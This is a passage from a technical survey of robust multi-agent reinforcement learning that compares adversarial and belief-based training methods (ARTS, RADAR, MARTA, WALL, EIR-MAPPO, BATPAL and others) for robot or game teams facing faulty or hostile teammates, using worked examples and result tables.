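Littman tested the method on a two-player soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. A player with the ball loses it by running into the other player, so a good defender stands where the attacker wants to go, much as a hostile agent does on a belt. He trained two policies with Minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, each for a million steps. Then he froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it.

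| Training method and training partner | Games won against a random player | Against a hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another Minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The four policies performed similarly against the random player. One of the Q-learning policies did best against the hand-written player, which Littman attributed to luck. But neither Q-learning policy scored a goal against its challenger, because Q-learning settles on one action for each situation and a challenger can learn to block it every time. In a fair game, a true max-min policy would win half its games against any challenger. Minimax-Q won fewer than half, so it had not finished learning after a million steps.

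The linear program has one constraint for each opponent action. If three of the four factory agents turn hostile and are treated as one opponent, that opponent has 216 joint actions. With fifteen hostile agents out of sixteen, it has about 470 billion, and the learner would have to solve a program of that size at every step.

### Treating every teammate as hostile

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, avoided this search with an *actor-critic* method called M3DDPG. Each agent has one network for its policy (the actor) and another that estimates its return (the critic). During training, the critic takes the observations and actions of all agents as input. M3DDPG makes each agent learn as though all the others were working against it.

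The method assumes continuous actions, such as a speed or a steering angle. Finding the exact worst combination of such actions would take too long, so M3DDPG only shifts each of the other agents' actions a little in the direction that lowers agent $i$'s estimated return:

$$a_j^{\star} = a_j - \alpha\,\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial a_j} \qquad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Suppose a teammate moves along a belt at a speed of 0.8, and the critic estimates that each extra unit of speed would add 5 to the return. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the shift is 0.1, so agent $i$ learns to cope with a teammate that moves at 0.7, which is slightly slower but not stopped. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.16 would bring the speed down to zero, but this relies on the slope at 0.8 holding all the way to a standstill.

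Li and colleagues describe this trade-off. If $\alpha$ is too small, the result may be far from a max-min policy, and if it is too large, the agents may fail to learn good policies. Their agents outperformed the baseline methods in four environments that mix cooperation and competition. In those environments an agent has real opponents whose behaviour may change, whereas a factory agent that distrusts all its teammates cannot rely on any of them to share the work.

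### Two policies for every place in the team

Phan and his colleagues wanted each agent to expect a mix of hostile and sound teammates. They started from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which trains a single simulated robot together with an adversary that learns to push it off balance. Their 2020 method, the Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS), moves the adversary from the environment into the team.

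ARTS keeps two policies for every place in the team, one for a protagonist and one for an antagonist. A team of $N$ agents therefore has a pool of $N$ protagonists and a pool of $N$ antagonists. The designer chooses the antagonist ratio $R$ before training and keeps it fixed. Each round then has four steps:

1. The program draws $N \cdot R$ places at random and fills them with their antagonists. Protagonists fill the other places.
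2. This mixed team plays one episode, and the program stores what happened.
3. The program updates a central value function, which estimates the protagonists' return from the full state and everyone's actions.
4. It adjusts the protagonists that played so that the estimated return rises, and the antagonists that played so that it falls.

Random placement avoids separate training for every possible line-up. In a team of eight with an antagonist ratio of 0.5, each agent could face 35 different groups of four antagonists. ARTS trains only sixteen policies, each of which must work in any line-up drawn. The team has 70 possible line-ups, so each comes up about 71 times in 5,000 episodes.

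Some cooperative learning methods require a team of fixed size. QMIX, for instance, combines a fixed number of individual values. When ARTS uses QMIX for the protagonists, it fills in the actions that the absent protagonists would have chosen, but leaves their networks unchanged.

Drawing the places at random also means that ARTS trains for the average group of changed agents, while a team's worst-case value depends on the most damaging group. Suppose a team of four finishes every job with an antagonist in place 2, 3 or 4, but none with an antagonist in place 1. Its average completion rate is 0.75 and its worst is 0. The difference matters little in the factory, because all agents start at an entry with random jobs and the places are much alike. It would matter more in a team with fixed roles, where one place may be far more critical than the others.

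### One protagonist against all the others

For the extreme case of a single sound agent, Phan and colleagues designed *QMixMax*, a faster approximation of Minimax-Q. It trains the antagonists with QMIX, whose learned function never decreases when one agent's individual value increases, so the antagonists find their best joint action when each picks its own highest-valued action. For seven antagonists with six actions each, the program compares 42 values instead of 279,936 combinations.

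The protagonist $i$ then learns towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a_i}\,\hat{Q}_\omega\big(s',\,\langle a_i,\,a^{\star}_{-i}\rangle\big)$$

where $\hat{Q}_\omega$ is the central value function and $a^{\star}_{-i}$ is the joint action that the antagonists have picked. This reverses the order of play. In Littman's linear program, the learner commits to its probabilities and the opponent replies. In QMixMax, the target assumes that the protagonist can reply to actions the antagonists have already chosen. In the game with T, I and B, such an agent 1 would always get at least 5, because it could answer a block by working individually. It can really guarantee only 4.55, so a target of this kind can overstate what a lone protagonist can achieve.

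### What ARTS achieved in the factory

Phan and colleagues trained teams of four and eight agents at antagonist ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, using QMIX and a neural-network version of independent Q-learning. They ran each combination 50 times, for 5,000 episodes each. They then tested the protagonists with agents from other training runs and recorded the share of protagonists that finished their jobs.

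Antagonists did not always slow learning. With four agents, QMIX reached a completion rate close to 1 in training, both without antagonists and at a ratio of 0.75. Independent learners also came close to 1 at that ratio, but they progressed much more slowly in a purely cooperative team. This is probably because credit assignment is easier at 0.75, where the team has only one protagonist and almost all the reward that agent receives depends on its own work.

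The benefit was clearest in tests with many antagonists. When antagonists made up three-quarters of the team or more, protagonists from purely cooperative training never had a completion rate above 0.5, while those trained with an antagonist ratio of 0.75 did well. When antagonists made up no more than half of the team, every QMIX version stayed above 0.5, including the one that had never trained with an antagonist. A factory owner who expects only a few changed agents would therefore gain less from ARTS than the results with many antagonists suggest.

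Protagonists trained at a high antagonist ratio (0.75), however, finished fewer jobs when their new teammates were cooperative. The effect was clearest for independent learners in the team of eight, which had a completion rate above 0.6 in tests where at least half of the team was hostile but did rather poorly with fewer antagonists. Phan and colleagues call this behaviour conservative. The antagonists learned to approach the protagonists and block their way, and the protagonists learned to avoid everyone because they could not tell antagonists from cooperative teammates.

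QMixMax produced poor protagonists in every test, though its antagonists were good at exposing weaknesses in other teams. The protagonists learned slightly faster than the others for the first 1,000 episodes but got much worse after about 3,000. In his dissertation, Phan takes this to mean that too many antagonists make the task too hard to learn. That cannot be the whole explanation for the team of four, because a ratio of 0.75 also pits one protagonist against three antagonists, and ordinary ARTS learned well at that ratio. The overstated target may have contributed.

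### How RADAR varies the number of antagonists

With a fixed ratio, the designer has to know in advance roughly how many agents will change. The 2021 paper by Phan and colleagues removes this choice by drawing a new ratio again and again during training. The method is called RADAR, short for Resilient Adversarial value Decomposition with Antagonist-Ratios, and it works as follows:

1. The program sets up $N$ protagonists and $N$ antagonists, each with its own policy and its own value function.
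2. At the start of each phase, it draws a ratio $R$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. For each episode of the phase, it picks $\lceil RN \rceil$ places at random for the antagonists and gives the other $\lfloor (1-R)N \rfloor$ to the protagonists. The brackets mean rounding up and rounding down.
4. The mixed team plays the episode. The program stores the states, observations, actions and protagonist rewards, along with a list of which agents were protagonists.
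5. In odd-numbered phases, the program updates the protagonists that played and leaves all antagonists unchanged. In even-numbered phases, it does the reverse.

Phan and colleagues ran 4,000 phases of ten episodes each. ARTS updates both sides after every episode, so each side learns against an opponent that keeps changing. RADAR holds one side fixed while the other learns, but each side then learns from only half of the phases.

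The value functions follow the sum of the value decomposition network, with a separate sum for each side:

$$\sum_{i \in D_{\text{pro}}} \hat{Q}_{i,\text{pro}}(\tau_i,a_i) \approx \frac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\,G_{\text{pro}}$$

$$\sum_{j \in D_{\text{ant}}} \hat{Q}_{j,\text{ant}}(\tau_j,a_j) \approx -\frac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\,G_{\text{pro}}$$

$D_{\text{pro}}$ and $D_{\text{ant}}$ are the protagonists and antagonists in the episode, and $G_{\text{pro}}$ is the protagonists' return. Suppose a team of sixteen draws a ratio of 0.3. Since $0.3 \times 16 = 4.8$, there are five antagonists and eleven protagonists. If the protagonists' return is 20, their target is

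$$\tfrac{11}{16} \times 20 = 13.75$$

and the antagonists' target is −13.75. In an odd phase, training moves the eleven protagonists' values towards a total of 13.75, or 1.25 each on average. In an even phase, it moves the five antagonists' values towards a total of −13.75, or −2.75 each.

A single sum over all sixteen agents would be useless because the two sides' returns always cancel out. The target would be $13.75 - 13.75 = 0$ in this episode and 0 in every other, however the agents behaved. A network could match it perfectly by giving every action of every agent a value of 0, so the agents would not learn which actions are good.

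A plain sum suits this purpose because it works for any number of agents, such as eleven protagonists in one phase and three in another. Training then compares the return after each action with what the agent's value function predicts for that situation, and makes the action more likely if the return is higher and less likely otherwise.

Phan and colleagues scaled the return by $|D_{\text{pro}}|/N$ so that episodes with few antagonists would not carry more weight. In a team of 16, this keeps a protagonist's average share of a given return at one-sixteenth, however many protagonists there are. But the return itself tends to grow with the number of protagonists, since each finishes its own job. If twelve protagonists earn 60 and four earn 20, the scaled targets are 45 and 5, so a threefold difference becomes ninefold. Phan and colleagues did not report a version without the factor, so its effect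 on the results is unknown.

Because the number of antagonists is rounded up, a team of sixteen gets anything from one to sixteen antagonists with equal probability. If implemented exactly as described, the procedure almost never trains an intact team, and one phase in sixteen has no protagonists at all, or one in four for a team of four. An actual program may handle these cases differently.

### How RADAR compared with other methods

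Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in factories with four and sixteen agents and in *predator-prey*, a game in which four or eight predators chase half as many randomly moving prey on a grid. A predator catches a prey by reaching the same cell while another predator is within sight. Like the factory agents, each predator sees an area of 5 × 5 cells.

The experiments compared RADAR with M3DDPG and three ordinary cooperative methods, with 20 training runs of 40,000 episodes for each method. The cooperative methods were independent learning, a method using QMIX, and COMA, which scores an agent's action by comparing it with what the team could have expected from that agent's other actions.

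The tests used agents from separate training runs. In some tests, cooperative newcomers took half the team's places, and in others antagonists took a quarter, half or three-quarters of them. The worst-case score is the lowest result across all these tests.

| Task | With cooperative newcomers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 predators | RADAR slightly behind the cooperative methods | RADAR and the cooperative methods close together |
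| Predator-prey, 8 predators | RADAR slightly behind | RADAR best |
| Factory, 4 agents | RADAR slightly behind | RADAR best |
| Factory, 16 agents | RADAR best | RADAR best |

Phan and colleagues suspect that training with antagonists makes RADAR perform slightly worse with cooperative newcomers. Its protagonists also had much less practice. In a team of sixteen, each protagonist plays in slightly under half of the episodes and learns only in odd phases, so it learns from about 9,400 of the 40,000 episodes, while the cooperative methods could train every agent on all of them. Performing only slightly worse with less than a quarter of the practice is a good result.

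The cooperative methods had especially poor worst-case scores in the factory with sixteen agents. Extra agents there mainly add traffic on the belts, a problem similar to one Bjerknes and Winfield found in larger robot swarms. Phan and colleagues had expected larger teams to do better, since they have more members to make up for those that fail. In both tasks, RADAR's advantage was greater in the larger teams.

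M3DDPG came last in every task, both with cooperative newcomers and in the worst case. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of reward to learn from. The comparison also put M3DDPG at some disadvantage, because it was designed for continuous actions and the researchers had to adapt it to discrete ones, such as moving one cell north.

These results come from small grid worlds and networks with only a few hundred units. The test antagonists came from versions of RADAR with a fixed ratio, so RADAR's protagonists may have faced behaviour similar to what they had trained against. An antagonist from an unrelated method, or one trained like Littman's challengers specifically to beat the finished team, might have done more damage.

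### Choosing the antagonist ratio

Phan and colleagues also trained RADAR with fixed ratios to find out whether changing the ratio mattered. In the factory with four agents, a ratio of 0 did better on average than one of 0.5. In the factory with sixteen, 0.5 was clearly better, although the jobs and machines were of the same kind as in the smaller factory. A ratio tuned on the small factory would therefore have been a bad choice for the large one. Drawing the ratio at random came first or second in both.

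The version with a single protagonist improved fastest at first, then peaked and declined. In the factory, the antagonists eventually learned to stall the lone protagonist. In ARTS, by contrast, a single protagonist among four agents still did well at the end of training. The learning methods were different, and ARTS also stopped after 5,000 episodes, so its antagonists may not have had enough time to become that good.

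Another version drew the ratio at random but used independent learning instead of the two sums. In the small factory, it did worse than every version with sums except the one with a single protagonist. In the large factory, it did better than sums trained without antagonists when the test included antagonists, so training with antagonists mattered more there than precise credit for each agent.

RADAR draws all ratios of antagonists with equal probability, so it has no ratio to tune, but that distribution is also a design choice. Suppose each of sixteen agents changes independently in 5 per cent of episodes. Then no agent changes in 44 per cent of episodes, one changes in 37 per cent and two change in 15 per cent. Only an eighth of RADAR's phases have one or two antagonists, and half have nine or more.

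Such large numbers of antagonists make sense if an operator updates most of the team in one night, or if a single flaw affects every copy of the same network. For independent breakdowns, a designer with a fault budget of four could draw between zero and four antagonists and use the saved episodes to train on likely cases. Phan and colleagues suggest adapting the draw to the agents' progress, but leave this to future work.

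### Later findings about antagonist training

It is still unclear whether the two sides should learn at the same time or in turns. *AdverSAR* (2022) trains search-and-rescue robots and an adversary in turns, holding one side fixed while the other learns. It presents the advantage of this order as a hypothesis. ARTS and RADAR differ in too many other ways for their results to show which approach is better.

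A later comparison found M3DDPG weak in other tasks too. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) let an adversary take over any one agent in a team and learn the most harmful policy for it. In a simulated battle, the adversary easily disrupted M3DDPG's agents. The paper's own method, EIR-MAPPO, has agents form beliefs about who is hostile, and it stayed close to its best possible performance in three environments. Its agents still concentrated their fire under attack and pulled weakened members back. They also cooperated about as well as agents from ordinary training when nobody was hostile, so protection against a changed agent need not make a team conservative.

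*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, that adversarial training often fails in cooperative tasks because agents learn to sabotage their own team. They block the task completely and the others stop learning, as happened to the lone protagonist in the factory. To prevent this, the paper allows only *rational* adversaries, whose policy would be the best choice with at least one possible partner. Such an adversary can follow an unfamiliar convention, for example, but cannot simply obstruct everyone.

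In the two-agent game, blocking always earns less than working individually, so under this restriction a rational agent 2 would never block, and agent 1 would only have to prepare for T and I. It would then do best by playing T with probability 1/4, which guarantees 5.5 instead of 4.55. This would suit a factory that expects well-made updates that behave differently. But if agent 2 broke down on the belt, agent 1 would earn only 3.75, because a broken robot blocks, and the training would have left that action out.

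## Training against rarer and more realistic faults

Training with antagonists in every episode tends to make a team overcautious, like the factory protagonists that learned to avoid all other agents. Constant hostility is also a poor model of most faults. A real agent may work properly for hours and then freeze for ten steps, perhaps in a spot that no other agent needs. Researchers have therefore tried making faults rarer, giving agents a way to judge which teammate is faulty, and training without a learned adversary.

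### Choosing the moment of a fault

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attributes the caution to adversaries that are active at every step. Its method, MARTA, adds two learners during training. The *Adversary* has a harmful substitute policy for each agent. The *Switcher* observes the whole team and decides at each step which agent, if any, should follow its substitute policy. The other agents keep their own policies and learn to cope.

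The Switcher's reward is the negative of the team's reward, less a cost $c$ for each fault:

$$r_{\text{switch}} = -\,r_t - c\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{an agent is faulty at step } t]$$

A well-trained Switcher therefore causes a fault only where the team's expected loss exceeds $c$. Suppose the team loses 0.3 points when an agent freezes in a quiet corner of the factory and 6 points when one freezes on the entry belt. With $c=1$, the Switcher would cause faults only on the belt. Lowering $c$ to 0 would make it cause faults in both places, reducing the method to ordinary worst-case training.

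If $c$ is hard to choose, the designer can instead limit how many faults the Switcher may cause during training. The Switcher observes how many it has left, so it can save them for when they matter most. This limit applies to the number of faults over time, unlike the fault budget $f$, which applies to the number of faulty members.

In Traffic Junction, a grid game in which agents must cross intersections without colliding, the Switcher caused most of its faults at intersections, entries and exits, even though nobody had marked these places as critical. In the factory, it would presumably target the entry belt in the same way.

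An earlier version of the paper, *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025), lists the returns in episodes with faults. In level-based foraging, agents collect food, and some items take several agents working together. In the pursuit game, they chase a moving target.

| Task | Learning method | Return without MARTA | Return with MARTA |
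|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | QMIX | −54.2 | −48.2 |
| Traffic Junction | Value decomposition network | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Foraging | Value decomposition network | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit | QMIX | 395 | 480 |

MARTA helped least in foraging with the value decomposition network, which already did well without it. The large gain with QMIX in the same game is less certain, because it comes from only three training runs and the results without MARTA varied widely. The later version adds battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. With QMIX, MARTA raised the return by 115 per cent in the three-unit battle but by only 9 per cent in the eight-unit one.

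The cost $c$ probably contributed little to the gains in the table, since Mguni and colleagues set it to zero unless they stated otherwise. A separate setting kept faults rare, with a probability of 0.1 to 0.4 per step. The comparison also mixes the effect of when faults occur with the effect of how harmful they are, because the ordinary learners trained with random faulty actions and MARTA's agents trained with the most harmful ones. In a further test in the pursuit game, the team did much worse when Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with a random trigger, which supports choosing when faults occur.

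Their convergence proof shows that training reaches a unique solution if the value estimates come from a table or a weighted sum of fixed features, but it doesn't cover the neural networks used in the experiments. The proof's update rule also fixes the faulty agent's action before the other agents choose their best reply, so it can overstate what those agents can guarantee, as QMixMax's target does.

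MARTA assumes that at most one agent is faulty at a time and that faults are short. In the published pseudocode, a fault ends at each step with a fixed probability. The researchers tried values from 0.5 to 0.95, so a fault lasts two steps or less on average unless the Switcher renews it. This training may not prepare a team for a robot that stays broken on a belt for the rest of the episode. It may also not help very small teams. In foraging with two agents, MARTA did worse than ordinary QMIX, which Mguni and colleagues attribute to the lack of spare members.

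### Evolved attackers and attacks on helpers

A team that always trains against the same attacker can overfit to it, just as agents overfit to their teammates. ROMANCE, a method by Yuan and colleagues (2023), therefore uses a population of attackers. Each attacker can interfere only a limited number of times per episode, by making an agent take the action with the lowest individual value. An evolutionary procedure keeps attackers that do a lot of damage and differ from one another, and the team trains against a selection of them.

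Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such attackers hit one agent at a time, so the others can learn to help it. In StarCraft, they might heal the unit or move in to guard it. The *Wolfpack attack* goes after these helpers as well:

1. A prediction model estimates how much the team's expected return would fall if an attack began at each of the next 20 steps. The program is more likely to choose a step with a large fall.
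2. At that step, the program picks an agent at random and makes it take the action that lowers the team's value most.
3. The program calculates how a learning update in response to this attack would change the other agents' individual values. It selects the agents whose preferences among actions would change most, since they are the likely helpers.
4. For the next three steps, it makes the selected agents take harmful actions too.

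An episode contains one or two such attacks, or at most eight attacked steps. Independent breakdowns would rarely follow this pattern, but a hazard that also stops the helpers could. For example, oil on a belt could stop one robot and then the robots sent to tow it away.

Lee and colleagues call training against this attack WALL. They compared it with other methods on six StarCraft battles, all using QMIX. The table gives the average percentage of battles won:

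| Training | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random faults | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL did best in every column, including against the kinds of attack the other methods had trained against. It also won as often as ordinary QMIX when there was no attack, so its agents had not become overcautious. The Wolfpack column favours WALL, though, because the attackers there used the same strategy as those WALL had trained against, although they came from other training runs.

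More damaging attacks did not always train teams better. Lee and colleagues found that teams became more robust when the first victim was chosen at random than when it was the agent whose loss would hurt most, because random choice produced more varied situations. In the eight-unit battle, attacking three helpers worked best, and the team learned less well when four were attacked.

ROMANCE and WALL both rely on attacks being brief. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, tested ROMANCE against attackers that controlled one agent for the whole episode. In a battle where the team had five units, ROMANCE's win rate fell from 97 per cent without an attack to between 5 and 23 per cent under attack. They concede that the comparison is unfair to a method designed for limited attacks, but the weakness still matters to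 an operator whose robots can break down for a whole shift.

### Updating a belief about each teammate

Sound agents could cooperate more if they knew which teammate was faulty. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* builds its EIR-MAPPO method on this idea. At the start of an episode, each agent is randomly assigned a *type*, sound or faulty, which its teammates cannot see. Each agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible set of faulty agents, and updates it as it observes the others.

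Let $z$ be one of these answers, such as "nobody" or "agent 3", and let $b_t(z)$ be its probability at step $t$. After the agent takes action $a_t$ and makes a new observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(z) = \frac{P(o_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, z)\; b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(o_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, z')\; b_t(z')}$$

where $\tau_t$ is the agent's history. Suppose a sound teammate stands still on a belt in 5 per cent of steps and a faulty one in 60 per cent, independently from step to step. An agent that starts with a belief of 10 per cent that its teammate is faulty should raise it to 57 per cent after seeing it stand still once, and to 94 per cent after a second time in a row. If the teammate had moved on at the first step, the belief would have fallen to about 4 per cent.

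The agent's policy takes the belief as an input, so the same agent can cooperate with a teammate it trusts and protect itself from one it suspects. Such methods aim for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each agent acts optimally given its current belief at every point in the episode, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

The game with T, I and B shows how this differs from plain max-min play. Suppose a sound agent 2 always plays T, and agent 1 believes with probability $b$ that agent 2 is hostile. If agent 1 plays T with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 1/11, it can expect

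$$(1-b)(4+6q) + b(5-5q)$$

This rises with $q$ as long as $b$ is below 6/11, so agent 1 should play T while its belief is below about 55 per cent. Above that, it should switch to the max-min policy and play T with probability 1/11. A plain max-min agent always acts as if $b$ were 1.

Over ten rounds, the Bayesian agent earns 100 points with a sound teammate, while the max-min agent earns about 45 whether its teammate is sound or hostile. A hostile teammate does the most harm to the Bayesian agent by blocking from the start. The Bayesian agent then earns nothing in the first round and 4.55 points in each of the other nine, or about 41 in total. Cooperating first to win trust would not help the hostile teammate, because each cooperative round gives the team 10 points. If one teammate in five is hostile, the Bayesian agent averages 88 points, nearly twice as many as the max-min agent, but its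 worst case is about 5 points lower.

This works because the first block wastes only one round. In the factory, an agent that stops on the entry belt may do all its damage at once. Beliefs are more useful for faults that agents can detect early enough to react to.

In the earlier comparison with M3DDPG, EIR-MAPPO held up well under attack. The tests by Kazari and Dán give a more mixed picture. They compared it with MAPPO, a standard actor-critic method for teams:

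| Test | EIR-MAPPO | Ordinary MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Five-unit battle, no attack | 96% won | 96% won |
| Five-unit battle, attacker from EIR-MAPPO's training | 20% won | 0% won |
| Ten-unit battle, no attack | 98% won | 100% won |
| Ten-unit battle, attacker from EIR-MAPPO's training | 83% won | 43% won |
| Foraging, no attack (score from 0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.97 |

EIR-MAPPO clearly improved results under attack in both battles, but its low foraging score without an attack suggests that beliefs do not always keep agents from being too cautious.

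The method also assumes that an agent's type stays the same throughout the episode. Evidence that one agent is faulty is of little use if a different agent fails later. Mguni and colleagues found that MARTA and EIR-MAPPO performed about equally well when the same agent was at risk of failing throughout, but MARTA did better in all four of their tasks when faults could move from agent to agent at any step.

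### Preparing for faults of different severity

EIR-MAPPO's agents train with worst-case adversaries only, so they may misjudge an agent that is merely slow or confused. Kazari and Dán address this with BATPAL, which trains the team against adversaries of several severities. They define the *severity* of a faulty policy $\rho$ by the damage it does to a *reference team* trained in the ordinary cooperative way:

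$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V_\rho}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the reference team's expected return when no agent is faulty, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return that one faulty agent can cause, and $V_\rho$ is the return with the faulty policy being measured. In the five-unit battle, the researchers used 15.3 for $V_{\max}$ and 4 for $V_{\min}$. An agent whose fault reduces the return to 10 therefore has a severity of 0.47.

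BATPAL divides the scale into $K$ equal levels, usually four, and trains one adversary for each. The level-two adversary, for instance, must keep the reference team's return between about 9.7 and 12.5. Within that range, it learns to do as much harm as possible to the team currently in training. If the reference team's return leaves the range, the program pushes it back. Without this rule, all four adversaries could end up behaving alike.

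The exact Bayesian update would require the probability of every observation under every possible fault. BATPAL instead uses a neural network with a memory to estimate which agent is faulty and how severely. During training, the program has access to the true fault and can use it to correct the estimate. After training, the agents have only the estimate.

Kazari and Dán prove that, against any fault at level $k$, a policy trained for that level and that faulty agent loses at most

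$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

compared with the best possible response. In the five-unit battle, this is about 2.8 points at level one and 11.3 at level four. But the proof assumes that agents see the full state, and it covers a policy made for one known agent and level. BATPAL's single policy first has to work out what kind of fault it is facing.

The next table shows the percentage of five-unit battles won. The teams in the last row had trained against the attack they faced and knew which one it was, so their results indicate roughly what was achievable.

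| Method | No attack | Level 1 | Level 4 | Unseen attacker that minimises reward | Unseen attacker that also avoids detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAPPO | 96 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 96 | 49 | 7 | 35 | 56 |
| BATPAL | 98 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Team that knows the attack | 100 | 96 | 73 | 75 | 90 |

BATPAL came close to the informed team against the most severe attacks but fell 30 points short of it against the mildest. Mild faults may be harder to recognise because the faulty agent still behaves much like a normal one. Two rival methods without beliefs did better than BATPAL in the level-one battles, winning 79 and 84 per cent of them.

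BATPAL beat other robust methods in seven of twelve comparisons (three methods on four tasks) against the attacks those methods had trained for, although Kazari and Dán write that it almost always wins in this setting. Its advantage is clearer against attackers that neither BATPAL nor the other methods had trained with.

In the five-unit battle, removing the belief cut the win rate against the unseen attacker that minimises reward from 72 per cent to 34 per cent or less. Giving the policy the true type instead of an estimate also resulted in 34 per cent. The researchers explain that the type describes how severe an attack is but not how the attacker behaves. A policy trained with true types may rely on them too much, whereas one trained with uncertain estimates has to keep watching what the teammate does.

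BATPAL normally assumes one faulty agent. It can treat a group of several faulty agents as a single adversary, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A ten-agent team has 120 groups of three. In the ten-unit battle, BATPAL won 32 per cent of the time with two agents under severe attack, more often than its rivals. With three, neither BATPAL nor its rivals won at all. Training BATPAL took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as training ordinary MAPPO, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 times for EIR-MAPPO.

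### Training without an adversary

The simplest alternative is to make agents fail at random during training. This adds little computation because it doesn't require training an adversary. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, it did better than ROMANCE in every test condition except the one with ROMANCE's own kind of attacker, and it raised the win rate against the Wolfpack attack from 39.4 to 63.5 per cent. These results make it a sensible minimum baseline for more elaborate methods.

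Random faults rarely occur at the worst moment. Suppose each of four agents spends 3 of an episode's 50 steps on the entry belt, and the program makes one random agent faulty at one random step. Only 6 per cent of episodes, or about 300 out of 5,000, will contain a fault on that belt. If the critical situation lasts a single step and involves one particular agent, only about 25 episodes will contain a fault at that point.

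Training with random actions hardly prepares a team for a dead motor, because an agent that picks any of the factory's six actions at random will do nothing ten times in a row only about once in 60 million attempts. The designer would also have to include complete stops, preferably with durations taken from maintenance records. Even then, this training may not protect the team against an intruder who has learned where a stop does the most harm.

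*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* leaves out faults altogether. It trains the team under normal conditions but penalises agents for reacting too strongly to what they observe:

$$r_t - \lambda\, I(\tau_i; a_i)$$

The *mutual information* $I(\tau_i; a_i)$ measures how much an agent's history reveals about its next action. It is zero if the agent acts the same way whatever it has seen. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that reacts less to its teammates is harder for a faulty teammate to mislead. The paper proves that this training raises a lower bound on an objective that combines normal and worst-case returns, so the team gains some protection without training against an adversary. In tests on StarCraft and robot swarms, the method withstood worst-case attackers better than the alternatives, and with real robots it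 outperformed the best alternative by about 14 per cent.

The penalty cannot tell a harmful reaction from a useful one. Suppose an agent finds a belt free half of the time, and earns 1 point for entering a free belt or waiting at an occupied one and nothing otherwise. For a single decision, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty makes the right choice with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\lambda}}$$

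The agent is almost always right with $\lambda=0.1$, but it is right 88 per cent of the time with $\lambda=0.5$ and only 62 per cent with $\lambda=2$. To keep a factory running when a robot breaks, the team has to react to what it sees and reroute, and too strong a penalty would hinder that response.

### Which method suits which fault

The choice depends mainly on how long faults last, how many agents they affect and whether somebody causes them on purpose.

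| Expected fault | Method to try | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, accidental breakdowns | Random faults, including complete stops | Rare faults at critical moments, deliberate attacks |
| Brief faults that matter only in a few places | MARTA | Lasting or simultaneous faults, very small teams |
| Brief attacks on single agents | ROMANCE | An agent that stays faulty, attacks on helpers |
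| Brief faults that spread to helpers | WALL | Faults that outlast those in training |
| One agent hostile for the whole episode | EIR-MAPPO | Faults that move between agents, milder faults |
| One agent faulty for the whole episode in an unknown way | BATPAL | Several faulty agents, faults that are hard to recognise |
| Unknown faults, with no resources to train adversaries | Mutual-information regularisation | Tasks that require close reactions to teammates |

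These methods cannot be ranked from the published numbers. In the same five-unit battle, ROMANCE won 80 per cent of the time against evolved attackers, 62 per cent against the Wolfpack attack and 5 per cent against the most damaging of the attackers that controlled an agent throughout. The first two figures come from Lee and colleagues and the third from Kazari and Dán, so a difference between two papers' results may be due more to the attacks than to the methods.

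The scales differ as well. Mguni and colleagues report percentage gains in return, which depend on where the scale has its zero. In Traffic Junction, the rise from −54.2 to −48.2 is a gain of 11 per cent, but it would be 13 per cent if every episode earned 100 points more. Kazari and Dán rescale their foraging results so that 0 stands for a reward of 0.4 and 1 for a reward of 0.74. Without an attack, EIR-MAPPO's rescaled score of 0.59 is nearly 40 per cent lower than ordinary MAPPO's, but its reward is only about 18 per cent lower.

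MARTA, WALL and BATPAL have each beaten older methods, but their papers do not compare the three. To choose among them, a factory owner would have to train all three on the same simulator and test them with the same faults, including some that were not used in training.

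## Protecting learning when agents exchange data

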